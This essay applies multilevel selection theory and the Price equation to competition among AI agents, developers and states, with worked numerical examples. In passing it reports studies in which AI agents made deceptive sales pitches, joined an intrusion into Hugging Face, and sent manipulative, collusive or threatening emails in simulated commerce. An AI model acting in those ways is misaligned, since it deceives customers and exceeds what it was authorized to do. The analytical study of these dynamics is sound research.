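# Multilevel selection and constrained AI agents: competition within markets, between developers and between states

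## Constrained agents and the levels at which selection acts

Multilevel selection theory, a branch of evolutionary biology, deals with traits that affect both how well an individual does against its neighbors and how well its group does against other groups. A trait can put an individual at a disadvantage within its group while giving the group an advantage over others. Biologists developed the theory to explain animals that make sacrifices for a herd or colony, but it applies to anything that varies, is copied and exists in groups. That includes AI agents, which are programs that carry out many-step tasks for a user with some freedom of choice.

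Suppose two agents sell headphones in the same online market. One refuses to claim falsely that the headphones are waterproof, while the other will do so if the sale depends on it. Other things being equal, the second agent closes more sales, and merchants choosing an agent will notice.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) built a version of this contest. A language model wrote rival pitches for the same product, simulated buyers chose between them, and El and Zou trained the model on the winners. After one form of this training, a small Llama model won about 56% of its contests against its untrained self, and human participants preferred its pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, a small increase but in the direction the headphone case would lead one to expect. The experiment does not establish that the extra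 false claims caused the extra sales. The abstract reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those two figures come from different training methods.

Suppose both kinds of agent operate in two jurisdictions, with invented numbers. North has 80 honest agents, which refuse to mislead, and 20 misleading ones, which do not refuse. South has 20 honest agents and 80 misleading ones. Misleading agents do better than honest ones in both places, but both kinds do better in North, because customers there have learned that they can usually believe an agent and so give agents more work. Over a year, each honest agent in North becomes 1.5 agents on average and each misleading one becomes 1.7, while in South the figures are 0.8 and 1.0. North ends the year with 120 honest agents out of 154, and South with 16 out of 96. The honest share has fallen from 80% to 78% in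 North and from 20% to 17% in South, but across the two together it has risen from 50% (100 of 200) to 54% (136 of 250).

A *constrained* agent keeps to certain limits even when breaking them would bring an advantage. For example, it tells the truth, stays within the scope its user authorized, and accepts shutdown. An *unconstrained* agent has no such limits, or drops them when doing so brings an advantage. It need not be malicious. The false claim about the headphones may come from an agent whose only aim is the sale.

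Many constraints do not put an agent at a competitive disadvantage. A headphone seller loses no sales by refusing to help with nerve gas. Some degree of honesty may also carry no disadvantage. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid against each other for contracts. Explicit permission to deceive made their bids more deceptive (a density of 0.62 on the paper's measure, against 0.36 where the instructions left the matter open) but not more successful. In that setting, a rule against wholesale lying would have put a bidder at little disadvantage, though a rule against all lying might have lost it contracts. Honesty may even win business where customers can check what they are told. The rest of the argument concerns constraints that lose business, because only those set one level of competition against another.

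"Lose" and "do better" here refer to *fitness*, the rate at which people or other programs copy, use, fund or imitate a variant. A very fit agent can still be a poor or dishonest product.

### What selection needs

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. Lewontin later called these variation, differential fitness and heredity, as quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*. The principles do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so cultural transmission would satisfy them as well as genes would. They do not require scarcity either. Two bacterial strains in a surplus of broth undergo selection if one divides faster. Selection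 can therefore act on AI agents even in a booming market with enough work for all of them.

Variation is easy to find in software. Developers release successive versions of a model, other people fine-tune those versions (train them further for a special purpose), and operators write different system prompts (standing instructions). A single developer's agents can also behave differently under pressure. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) describe an OpenAI evaluation in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The investigators also documented refusals and restraint.

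The best evidence for heredity comes from that same platform. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced descent among 1.86 million models, including one IBM model with 146 descendants over several generations. Models of one family resembled each other more than random pairs did, but two fine-tunes of the same parent tended to be more alike than parent and child. Developers change their models fast and in the same directions. The comparison uses descriptive text such as licenses, languages and tags, so it doesn't show how faithfully a fine-tune inherits a trait like honesty. The Hungarian research network HUN-REN, announcing work by some of its own scientists, noted that evolving AI could also inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without depending on chance mutations.

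Differences in fitness depend on who decides which agents run. At first people will decide, because, as *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) points out, they allocate the computing resources and so determine which lineages grow. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call this the "breeder" scenario, since people set the criteria and control reproduction much as they do with cattle. They contrast it with an "ecosystem" scenario, in which variants spread by their own success in an open environment. A market of agents is somewhere between the two. Merchants choose agents based on sales, and none of them has decided what the whole population of agents should be like.

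*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) combines all three conditions in one experiment. Twenty agents, all running the same Claude model and differing only in their system prompts, solved arithmetic problems for pay over 25 rounds. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, each using a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% when the market fined wrong answers. It fell from 37% to 10% when the market ignored wrong answers and charged for each token of output (a token is a fragment of a word), because prompts that stopped agents from writing out their working cut costs but led to more errors. No agent knew the rules or received any feedback, so the agents were not adapting strategically. The same trait helped agents under one market's rules and hurt them under another's, and this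 lesson carries over to honesty even though accuracy at arithmetic is a different trait.

In a third arm, chance alone decided which agents left and which were copied. Accuracy rose there too, from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs the change was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the rewording itself may have made prompts more likely to produce careful work. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's stricter version of Lewontin's recipe addresses this by requiring that the trait help to cause the differences in reproduction and that offspring inherit it without directional bias. Software often doesn't meet the second condition, because a developer who retrains an agent changes it on purpose. *Transmission*, the change between one version and its successor, therefore has to be explained separately from selection.

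The time span over which one measures fitness also matters. Brennan and colleagues imagine a lineage of copies that all face the same choice each generation, between finishing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in 20%, and copies that choose wrongly leave no descendants. A copy that always picks the task succeeds 80% of the time, the best that any single copy can do. But a lineage made up of such copies dies out in the first generation that rewards the rule. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run splits its copies 80 to 20, although a copy in it succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). In this stylized case, the best strategy for a single copy differs from the best strategy for the lineage, even without a rival group. The result depends on every copy in a generation facing the same environment, and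 on failure being total.

### Agents, developers and states

A *group* is a set of agents that share a fate. Agents in one market share its reputation with customers, those of one developer share its finances, training methods and scandals, and those under one state share its laws. Philosophers of biology use a stricter term, "interactor", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains as an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that causes differences in replication. A developer comes close to this, because if regulators shut it down, all its agents are shut down too. A market of independent sellers is much less cohesive.

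Competition then runs at three levels, and the biological words change their meaning from one to the next.

| What competes | Growth | Death | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in a market | More customers, more running copies | Customers leave, or the operator switches the agent off | Operators reuse its prompt, weights or design |
| Developers | More users, revenue and computing power | Bankruptcy, takeover or forced closure | Rivals adopt its methods or rules; former staff found similar firms |
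| States | A larger share of AI use, output or power | Conquest or collapse, both rare | Other governments adopt its laws |

Selection *within* a group changes a trait's frequency because some members multiply faster than others. Selection *between* groups changes it because some groups grow faster than others, replace them or are imitated by them. Markets, developers and states overlap, so they do not nest like the Russian dolls to which biologists often compare levels of selection. One developer sells in many states, and agents from several developers meet in one market. An agent therefore belongs to a market, a developer and a state at once, and may gain in one of these groups what it loses in another.

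In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues mainly that competition will favor selfish AI systems, but he also applies the three conditions for natural selection to states' legal systems. Legal systems differ in their rules, they persist through education and practice, and in his view the fairer and more efficient ones tend to survive. The last claim is as much a hope as a finding, but the first two are plainly true, and governments do copy each other's statutes.

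Selection between groups also requires that the groups differ from one another. One study suggests that developers may differ less from each other than the models of a single developer do. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, examined 2,583 emails between agents that ran rival vending-machine businesses for a simulated year, and classed 12.6% of them as false, manipulative, collusive or threatening. The average rates for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had a standard deviation of 2.17 percentage points, while the standard deviation among a single developer's models was 10.04 points on average. This evidence is limited, since it covers only three developers and a dozen models, some of which sent a few dozen emails or fewer. If the pattern holds, though, a customer who wants a truthful agent will learn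 more from the model's version than from its brand, and a developer will find it hard to profit from a reputation for truthfulness that does not fit all its models.

### The quarrel over group selection

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin argued that a tribe whose members were ready to aid one another and sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes. But he also saw that the bravest members would often die childless. Some later naturalists were less careful. Konrad Lorenz wrote of behavior that served the good of the species, and in 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards popularized group selection as an explanation for why animals might limit their own breeding to benefit the population.

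John Maynard Smith attacked this idea in 1964 and George C. Williams in 1966. If an unrestrained breeder enters a restrained group, by mutation or by migration, its descendants will crowd out the others. The group might eventually suffer, but individuals are born and die far faster than groups do, so the unrestrained type spreads within the group before selection between groups can stop it. Most biologists accepted the criticism and explained sacrifice instead by W. D. Hamilton's theory of kin selection, in which sacrifice spreads when it benefits relatives who carry the same genes. In a 1970 survey of the field, Lewontin found a great deal of theory about selection above and below the individual but "virtually a complete absence" of direct verification. He did have some cases in which selection at different levels worked in opposite directions. In the mold *Aspergillus*, a mutant particle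 displaces the normal one inside the cell, but a mold that carries only the mutant dies.

The revival began with George Price, who in the early 1970s published an equation that separates change within groups from change between them. Hamilton used it in 1975 to reformulate his own theory. In 1994 the biologist David Sloan Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that the case against group selection had gone too far, and their version became known as multilevel selection theory. David Sloan Wilson and E. O. Wilson later blamed part of what they called the "theoretical disarray" of sociobiology on researchers' reluctance to revisit the rejection of group selection in the 1960s. When E. O. Wilson and two mathematical biologists pressed a similar case in *Nature* in 2010, 137 colleagues signed a reply that accused them of misunderstanding the theory. Much of the dispute is about accounting,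 because with a broad enough definition of relatedness, kin selection and multilevel selection are two ways of dividing up the same births. The empirical question is how large the between-group part is in nature, and most behavioral biologists still doubt that it is very large.

Some of the confusion came from using one name for two processes, which John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler distinguished in 1988. In the first, groups matter because they affect their members' success, and one counts members. North and South are an example, since nobody founded a new jurisdiction and all the arithmetic concerned agents. In the second, the groups themselves multiply, and one counts groups. A developer that grows tenfold while keeping its agents honest has done very well in the first sense but has not reproduced in the second. If its engineers leave and start two companies with the same rules, it has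 two offspring, however few agents those companies run. Imitation also belongs to the second process, because a rival that adopts the rules becomes a copy in that respect. States rarely reproduce by splitting, so the second process must happen mostly through imitation at their level.

Constrained agents can still gain or lose ground overall. In the example of North and South they gained, but only because everyone in North benefited so much from honest company. Suppose that benefit disappears, and in both jurisdictions each constrained agent leaves 1.0 successors and each unconstrained one 1.2. The handicap inside each jurisdiction is still 0.2, but the constrained share across the two falls from 50% to 45%. Which level prevails depends on how much a group gains from its constrained members, how different the groups are, and how easily an unconstrained agent can move in.

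## How the Price equation separates the two levels

In the example of North and South, the share of honest agents fell in both jurisdictions but rose overall. The Price equation compares a population at two moments and accounts for the whole change in a trait's average. It shows how much of that change comes from competition within groups and how much from competition between them.

### Deriving the equation

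Frank (2012) derives the Price equation in a few lines of algebra in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. We sort the agents into types, indexed by i. A type may be a single agent, a version of a model or any other class.

- qᵢ is the share of the starting population that belongs to type i.
- wᵢ is the fitness of type i, meaning the number of successors each of its agents leaves. The average over all agents is w̄.
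- zᵢ is the trait. Let it be 1 for a constrained agent and 0 for an unconstrained one, so that its average, z̄, is the constrained share.
- Δzᵢ is the difference between the average trait of type i's successors and the trait of type i itself.

Successors always count under the type of their ancestor, even if they have changed. Type i therefore accounts for a share qᵢwᵢ/w̄ of the next population, and its successors have an average trait of zᵢ + Δzᵢ. The new average of the trait is the sum of these products over all types. Subtract the old average, multiply through by w̄, and the change is

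w̄ Δz̄ = Σ qᵢ(wᵢ − w̄)zᵢ + Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ

The left-hand sum is the covariance of fitness and trait, and the right-hand sum is the average of fitness times change in trait. In the usual notation, with E for an average over all agents,

**w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)**

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when agents with the trait leave more successors than agents without it, and negative when they leave fewer. It covers the whole population, so it has no sampling error, but *Natural Selection beyond Life?* points out that chance alone can inflate it. If a fashion for headphones happens to enrich the merchants who use constrained agents, the covariance rises even though the agents' honesty did not cause the merchants' gains. E(w Δz) is the transmission term, which is zero as long as successors resemble their ancestors.

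### Two markets

Groups enter when one applies the equation twice. Start by treating each market as a single unit, with an average fitness W and a constrained share p. The selection term is then Cov(W, p), and what remains is the average of W Δp, the change inside each market. But a market is also a population of agents, so the same equation gives W Δp as a covariance inside that market plus a transmission term. Putting this back gives

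**w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(W, p) + average of Cov(w, z) inside each market + E(w Δz)**

Separated by level, the Price equation has a between-group term, a within-group term and a transmission term. Averages over markets weight each market by its number of agents. According to Frank, essentially all modern discussion of group selection derives from this separation, which Price published in 1972. One can repeat it at each further level, for instance for agents in firms and firms in states.

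In a hypothetical example, markets A and B have 100 agents each. At the start, 80% of A's agents and 20% of B's are constrained. A constrained agent has fitness 0.9 + p and an unconstrained one 1.1 + p, where p is the constrained share of agents in its market. Every agent therefore leaves more successors when more agents in its market are constrained, but in either market a constrained agent leaves 0.2 fewer successors than an unconstrained one.

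| | Market A | Market B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained agents at the start | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Unconstrained agents at the start | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Successors per constrained agent | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.58 |
| Successors per unconstrained agent | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.42 |
| Constrained agents after one round | 136 | 22 | 158 |
| Unconstrained agents after one round | 38 | 104 | 142 |
| Constrained share, before and after | 80% → 78.2% | 20% → 17.5% | 50% → 52.7% |

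The constrained share of agents falls in each market but rises in the two combined, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. It happens because most constrained agents work in market A, which grows from 100 agents to 174, while B grows only from 100 to 126. Constrained agents therefore leave more successors on average (1.58 against 1.42), as the right-hand column shows.

The between-group term, Cov(W, p), is the covariance between the markets' mean fitness and their constrained share. A's mean fitness is 1.74, which is 0.24 above the overall mean of 1.5, and its constrained share is 0.3 above the overall share. B is below both averages by the same amounts, so the product of the deviations is 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072 in both markets, and Cov(W, p) is +0.072. Within a market, the covariance is the constrained share times the unconstrained share times the difference in fitness, which is 0.8 × 0.2 ×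 (−0.2) = −0.032 in A and the same in B. No agent changes its type, so the transmission term is zero. The sum is 0.072 − 0.032 = 0.040, and dividing it by the mean fitness of 1.5 gives 0.0267, the rise in the overall constrained share from 50% to 52.7%.

Groups can grow through migration as well as through new copies. *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* uses the same split for groups that grow through migration, with each group's share of the population rising or falling in proportion to its relative payoff. Merchants who move their business from B to A would affect the calculation in the same way.

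### How different the markets must be

The example becomes more useful when letters replace some of the numbers. Write fitness as w = 1.1 + bp − cz, where b is the benefit of constrained company (here 1) and c is the cost of being constrained (here 0.2). A market with more constrained agents has more of the benefit, but it also has more agents that pay the cost, so the between-group term is (b − c)Var(p). The within-group term is −c times the average of p(1 − p). Since the total variance of the trait, Var(z), is Var(p) plus that same average, the two terms add up to

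w̄ Δz̄ = b Var(p) − c Var(z)

The constrained share therefore rises when

**F > c/b, where F = Var(p)/Var(z)**

F is the fraction of the total variance that lies between groups. It is 0 if every market has the same mix of agents and 1 if each market contains only one kind. In the example, Var(p) is 0.09 and Var(z) is 0.25, so F is 0.36, well above the threshold c/b of 0.2.

F can also be read as the difference between the share of constrained agents in the average constrained agent's market and the share in the average unconstrained agent's market. The first is 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and the second is 32%, so the difference is again 0.36. A constrained agent loses 0.2 because of its limits but gains 0.36 from having more constrained agents in its market. The condition has the form of Hamilton's rule for kin selection, under which sacrifice spreads if relatedness times benefit exceeds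 cost, with F in place of relatedness. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* describes the general mechanism: when like joins like, groups become more uniform, so selection within groups has less variation to act on and selection between groups has more.

This condition is hard to meet. For two markets of equal size that average 50%, F is the square of the gap between their constrained shares, so with these values of b and c the gap must exceed about 45 percentage points. If A had 60% constrained agents and B had 40%, F would be only 0.04, and the overall share would fall to 47.3% in one round. In the vending-machine emails that Li, Acquisti and colleagues classified, misconduct varied far less between developers than among one developer's models, which would put F near 0.04. The benefit of being among constrained agents would then have to be more than 20 times the cost of being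 constrained. With so few developers, this is more an illustration than an estimate, but it shows how strongly the result depends on differences between groups.

Running the two markets on for more rounds, with the same rules, shows how F changes.

| Round | Share in A | Share in B | Overall share | A's part of all agents | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 50% | 0.360 |
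| 1 | 78.2% | 17.5% | 52.7% | 58% | 0.360 |
| 3 | 74.1% | 13.0% | 57.5% | 73% | 0.301 |
| 5 | 69.4% | 9.5% | 59.9% | 84% | 0.199 |
| 8 | 61.2% | 5.7% | 57.7% | 94% | 0.075 |
| 12 | 48.6% | 2.7% | 47.8% | 98% | 0.016 |

The overall share peaks at just under 60% in round five, when F drops below 0.2, and by round twelve it is lower than at the start. The gap between the markets hardly closes in the first five rounds, but A comes to hold nearly all the agents, and a difference between two markets has little effect on the overall share once one of them is almost empty. Meanwhile, unconstrained agents keep gaining inside A. The constrained share would in time approach zero, because nothing in the example creates a new market with a different mix. Models that predict the size of the two terms need to include a process that creates such markets.

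Price came to think less of his equation. *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* cites a letter to Hamilton of August 1973, in which he complained that the equation did not distinguish between selection pressure and the properties of the population. In the example, the between-group term of 0.072 is 0.8 × 0.09, where 0.8 is the strength of selection between markets and 0.09 describes how the agents happened to be distributed. The same 0.072 could result from strong selection among similar markets or weak selection among very different ones.

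### Change without selection

Now suppose that every agent leaves exactly one successor, so there is no selection and the covariance is zero. A developer that supplies 30 of the 100 constrained agents retrains them to close more sales, and they lose their limits in the process. The transmission term is −30/200, or −0.15, and the constrained share drops from 50% to 35%, even though no customer or merchant has preferred one kind of agent to the other.

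Retraining can easily outweigh both kinds of selection. In the first round of the two markets, constrained agents left 158 successors. If retraining makes one in ten of those unconstrained, the transmission term is −0.079, against +0.040 for selection at both levels together, and the overall share of constrained agents ends at 47.4% instead of 52.7%. Losing about one successor in twenty is enough to cancel the gain from selection. Conversely, a developer that retrains agents to be honest can raise the constrained share even when selection in the market lowers it.

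In the arithmetic experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, rewording the prompts may have raised accuracy without any selection, and that effect would also belong in the transmission term. Among developers, Anthropic's 2026 change to its safety policy was transmission, since a rule changed without one company replacing another.

Frank stresses that this term covers everything the selection term leaves out, including a lightning strike. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*, which applies the equation to the rules of online communities, treats the term as random change. That reading does not suit AI developers, because random changes tend to cancel out over many agents, while a developer that retrains its products changes them all in the direction it wants.

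The equation weights each change by fitness, which matters when developers build many versions and release few. A prototype with loosened constraints that nobody deploys has a fitness of zero and adds nothing to E(w Δz). In an alternative form of the equation, the transmission term is the unweighted average of Δz, so it includes the prototype, and the selection term changes to keep the total the same. The philosopher Samir Okasha preferred this form because it keeps fitness out of the transmission term. Frank sees no reason to settle on one form, and both are informative for AI agents because the unweighted average describes what developers build and the weighted average describes what reaches users.

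Some agents have no ancestor because somebody wrote them from scratch. Benjamin Kerr and Peter Godfrey-Smith extended the equation in 2009 to cover such cases. In Frank's simplified version, newcomers that make up a fraction m of the next population add the term m × (newcomers' average trait − old average), and the other terms are multiplied by 1 − m. If 75 new agents join the 300 successors in the two markets and 30% of the newcomers are constrained, the overall share ends at 48.1%. In a young industry, where many agents are new, the newcomers' term could be the largest.

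### Firms with human and AI members

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) extends the equation to organizations that employ both people and AI agents. The trait is performance, written π, and fitness is the influence a member gains, such as promotion for a person or wider deployment for an AI agent. The groups are teams, departments or whole firms. Harré asks when a firm's internal rules align its members' success with the firm's success.

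Harré's starting equation has a between-group and a within-group term but no transmission term. This is a serious omission for AI agents, because an agent that learns on the job changes its performance without any selection, and Harré notes that AI agents adapt within milliseconds while people take days or weeks. His formula for the between-group term also gives every group the same weight, which would be wrong in the two markets from the second round on, when A already has 58% of the agents.

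He then divides the within-group term into four covariances. The first relates human fitness to human performance, and the second relates AI fitness to AI performance. The other two relate human fitness to AI performance and AI fitness to human performance. The idea behind these last two is reasonable, since successful employees may get better AI tools, and good employees may make the tools they use look good, so that the company extends those tools to more tasks.

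These cross terms do not follow from the Price equation. If h is the share of humans in a firm and a the share of AI agents, the covariance of fitness and performance inside the firm is

Cov(w, π) = h × Cov among humans + a × Cov among AI agents + h × a × (difference in mean fitness) × (difference in mean performance)

The last term compares the average human with the average AI agent. No term multiplies a human's fitness by an AI agent's performance. Harré's cross terms multiply each human's distance from the human average by each AI agent's distance from the AI average. If all pairs have equal weight, the distances above and below each average cancel, so the result is always zero. Harré also allows pairs to be weighted by how closely they work together. The terms can then differ from zero, but the two sides of the equation may no longer be equal.

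Harré's version leaves out the effect of AI agents multiplying faster than people, the change one would most want such an equation to measure. For example, a firm has 50 people who each score 4 on performance and 50 AI agents that each score 6. Over a year the number of people stays the same and the number of AI agents doubles, so average performance rises from 5 to 5.33. Harré's equation gives no change, because every covariance in it is zero whatever the weights when all the people are alike and all the AI agents are alike, and there is no between-group term with a single firm. The correct last term is 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 2) × (4 − 6) = 0.5, which equals the mean fitness of 1.5 times the rise of 0.33.

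The cross terms could still be useful as a measure of who works with whom. But if a good AI partner helps an employee win promotion, that effect is already part of the employee's fitness. Adding another term does not separate it from the rest, so one would have to estimate it with a regression.

Harré's model of how rules spread does not depend on these terms being right. It begins with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players who cooperate get one year in jail each and two who defect get two years each, while a lone defector goes free and the partner gets three. Without further penalties, each player does better by defecting. Harré adds a penalty of λ years for every defection already on a player's record. If λ is 0.4, a player with three defections faces an extra 1.2 years for the next one, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

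Each set of rules leads to its own pattern of behavior and payoffs. The fitness of a rule set is a weighted sum of the average human payoff, the average AI payoff and the covariance between the two, minus the cost of running the rules. Rule sets spread through a population of firms at a rate equal to their fitness minus the average fitness. In an invented example, a sanctioning rule has a weighted sum of 1.5 and costs 0.2 to run, so its fitness is 1.3. It will displace a lax rule that has a weighted sum of 1.2 and costs nothing. If monitoring becomes more expensive and the cost rises to 0.4, the sanctioning rule's fitness falls to 1.1 and the lax rule displaces it.

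The model uses the Price equation's selection term, with firms carrying the rule sets that multiply. It has no transmission term because firms never change their rules. Constraints can survive among agents that would be better off without them, provided that the burden of oversight is small compared with the benefit of cooperation. The covariance in the fitness formula is zero if every human works equally with every AI agent. Harré gives no values for the weights and leaves open how to measure the cross terms. His case studies, which include Maine's lobster fisheries and a scheduling system at Amazon, describe rules that lasted or failed but don't measure any of these quantities.

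### Is it only bookkeeping?

Critics have long said that the Price equation explains nothing. In a 2011 book that Frank quotes at length, Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield called it a tautology that can mislead biologists into thinking they have built a model. In 2012, the economist Matthijs van Veelen and three colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to always score one more goal than the opponent, which is true but unhelpful.

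Frank replied that he had called the equation a tautology himself in 1995 and did not mean it as an insult. Much of mathematics consists of writing the same thing in another form, and some forms are more informative than others. He also denied that the failure to predict was a defect specific to this equation. Any method needs assumptions about what happens next, and with the same assumptions the Price equation makes the same predictions as any other method. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, similarly considers the equation useful mainly as a general theory of selection and only secondarily for forecasting.

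After the first round in the two markets, the between-market term is +0.072, the within-market term is −0.032, and the overall share is 52.7%. If the agents stay where they are, the share rises to 55.3% in the next round. If operators spread all the agents evenly over both markets, F drops to zero and the share falls to 49.4%. The critics and the defenders agree that the first round's figures don't show which of the two will happen.

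*The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) makes the objection more precise. Researchers usually interpret the covariance through regression coefficients such as b and c, which requires choosing a statistical model. Van Veelen proves that every model with a constant and a linear term has its own Price-like equation, and that all of these equations are exactly true of any data. He simulated a population in which fitness grew with the square of a genetic score and had no linear part. The usual linear version of the equation still balanced exactly, but it gave a linear effect of 0.984 when the true value was 0. That the equation balances is therefore no evidence that its coefficients mean anything. *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* makes the same complaint about research on cultural group selection.

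Changing the two-market example shows how easily this could happen with AI agents. Suppose that the benefit of sharing a market with constrained agents grows with the square of their share, p, perhaps because customers begin to trust a market only once most of its agents are trustworthy. Let constrained agents have fitness 1.06 + p² and unconstrained ones 1.26 + p². At shares of 80% and 20%, these formulas give 1.7, 1.9, 1.1 and 1.3, the same numbers as in the original example, so the first round and the estimate b = 1 are also the same. But after five rounds, the new estimate of b is about 0.79. According to van Veelen, coefficients that change as the population changes are a symptom of a model that is too simple.

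This objection is sound, and Frank's reply does not remove it, but it concerns how people interpret the coefficients. The split into +0.072 and −0.032 requires no regression and is correct under either formula. Frank (2026) makes much the same distinction in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*. He shows that the Price equation shares its algebra with a method economists use to divide up wage gaps, and that such a division is only descriptive until someone adds causal assumptions. The condition F > c/b already depends on a causal assumption, because it holds only where the company an agent keeps has a steady, linear effect.

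### When groups have no effect

Another objection is that the between-group term may reflect a by-product of individual selection rather than selection between groups. Suppose agents no longer benefit from being among honest ones, so that in either market a constrained agent leaves 1.0 successors and an unconstrained one 1.2. A still grows more slowly than B (1.04 against 1.16) because it contains more constrained agents, and the Price equation gives a between-group term of −0.018. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations*, a study of aggressive mating, avoided the equation for this reason.

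That study instead used contextual analysis, a method that Lorraine Heisler and John Damuth brought into evolutionary biology. As *Plant cooperation* explains, researchers measure individuals in several groups and regress their fitness on their own trait and on the group's trait, usually its average. Group selection means that the group's trait affects fitness after controlling for the individual's own trait. For the two markets, the regression gives −c for an agent's own type and b for its group's trait, and the change splits into −c Var(z) and b Var(p). If the group's trait has no effect on fitness, b is zero and so is the group part, as it should be.

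But contextual analysis has a flaw too, because it can find a group effect when no group outgrows another. Suppose that each market has a fixed amount of work and always ends the round with 150 agents, and that fitness is 1.5 + 0.2p − 0.2z. Neither market outgrows the other, but an agent in A does better than one of the same type in B because more of its rivals are constrained and leave it business. The regression counts this advantage as a group effect.

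| Case | Price: between, within | Contextual: group, individual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained company helps everyone | +0.072, −0.032 | +0.090, −0.050 | +0.040 |
| Company makes no difference | −0.018, −0.032 | 0, −0.050 | −0.050 |
| Markets of fixed size | 0, −0.032 | +0.018, −0.050 | −0.032 |

Okasha presented contextual analysis as an alternative to the Price equation. Frank answered that it is an extension, since it is derived by putting a regression equation for fitness into the covariance. The two methods give the same total, which supports Frank on the algebra but does not settle which split describes the causes. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026), a review of 94 studies, concludes that the between-group and within-group terms cannot by themselves identify the level at which selection acts, because that depends on the process behind the numbers. Of the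 68 studies that discussed the related claim that group selection and kin selection are equivalent, 53 accepted it only with qualifications or in some cases, and three rejected it outright, though a single author did all the coding.

For constrained agents, the Price split shows whether honest markets are outgrowing dishonest ones, while the regression estimates whether making one market more honest would help the agents in it. The regression needs many markets, because with only two, the effect of honest company can't be separated from any other difference between them, such as richer customers in A. Average honesty may also be the wrong group trait to measure. *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild* used features of each group's social network, which no single animal possesses. The equivalent for a market might be its refund policy or its system of customer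 reviews, which can make honesty more profitable without any change in the agents.

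## What decides which level wins

The condition F > c/b applies to a single round and takes the differences between groups as given. Which level wins in the long run depends on how groups form, grow, mix and disappear. Most models of this use a game in which a *cooperator* gives up an amount c so that its partner gains b, while a *defector* does neither. The constrained agents in the two markets are cooperators, with b = 1 and c = 0.2, because each gives up some business and adds to the trust that benefits every agent in its market.

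### Number and size of groups

Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, describe a population of m groups, each with room for n members. Members play the game inside their group, those with higher payoffs reproduce faster, and offspring stay where they were born. A group that reaches its maximum size sometimes splits in two, and another group, picked at random, then disappears. Groups with many cooperators fill up sooner and so split more often. Selection favors cooperation when

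**b/c > 1 + n/m**

"Favors" means that a single cooperator has a better chance of taking over the population than it would if the trait made no difference. The formula assumes that payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction and that splits are rare, so each group consists of only one type by the time it splits. A cooperator's descendants must first replace the defectors in their own group, which takes about n replacements, each at a disadvantage of c. Groups of cooperators must then replace groups of defectors, which takes about m replacements, each with an advantage of b − c. Selection favors cooperation if m(b − c) exceeds nc, and dividing both sides by mc gives the formula.

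If a population of 1,000 is split into 100 groups of 10, the benefit must be more than 1.1 times the cost. If it is split into 10 groups of 100, the benefit must be more than 11 times the cost. The formula is an approximation for large numbers, and with only ten groups the exact figure is nearer 13. The two markets' ratio of 5 would be well above the threshold in the first case and far below it in the second.

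A few developers with many agents each resemble the second population, but n is the number of members that vary and reproduce separately, and running copies of one model do neither. If each of ten developers offers 20 versions among which customers choose, the formula requires a benefit only 3 times the cost. Counting a million running agents per developer instead would raise the required ratio to about 100,000, which would rule out constrained agents altogether. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on what one counts as an individual, which the formula cannot determine.

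The model fits developers badly in other ways. Developers rarely split when they grow, and those that fail are not a random sample. In the model, cooperators take over a group of defectors only by luck, which almost never happens in a large group. But a developer can constrain or unconstrain all its agents with one decision.

Every group in the model also competes equally with every other. *The cancellation effect at the group level* finds this assumption throughout the literature on group selection. If competition is local and cooperative groups are neighbors, they mostly take space from each other. Developers of constrained agents could have this problem if they all sell to the same banks and hospitals, because they would then be taking customers from each other.

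### Relative speed

A developer can replace an agent within weeks, while developers themselves come and go over years. Maynard Smith's objection to group selection was about this kind of gap, and later models put a number on it. Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*, imagine infinitely many large groups and follow f, the density of groups in which a share x of the members cooperate:

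**∂f/∂t = ∂/∂x [x(1 − x) s(x) f] + λ f [G(x) − Ḡ]**

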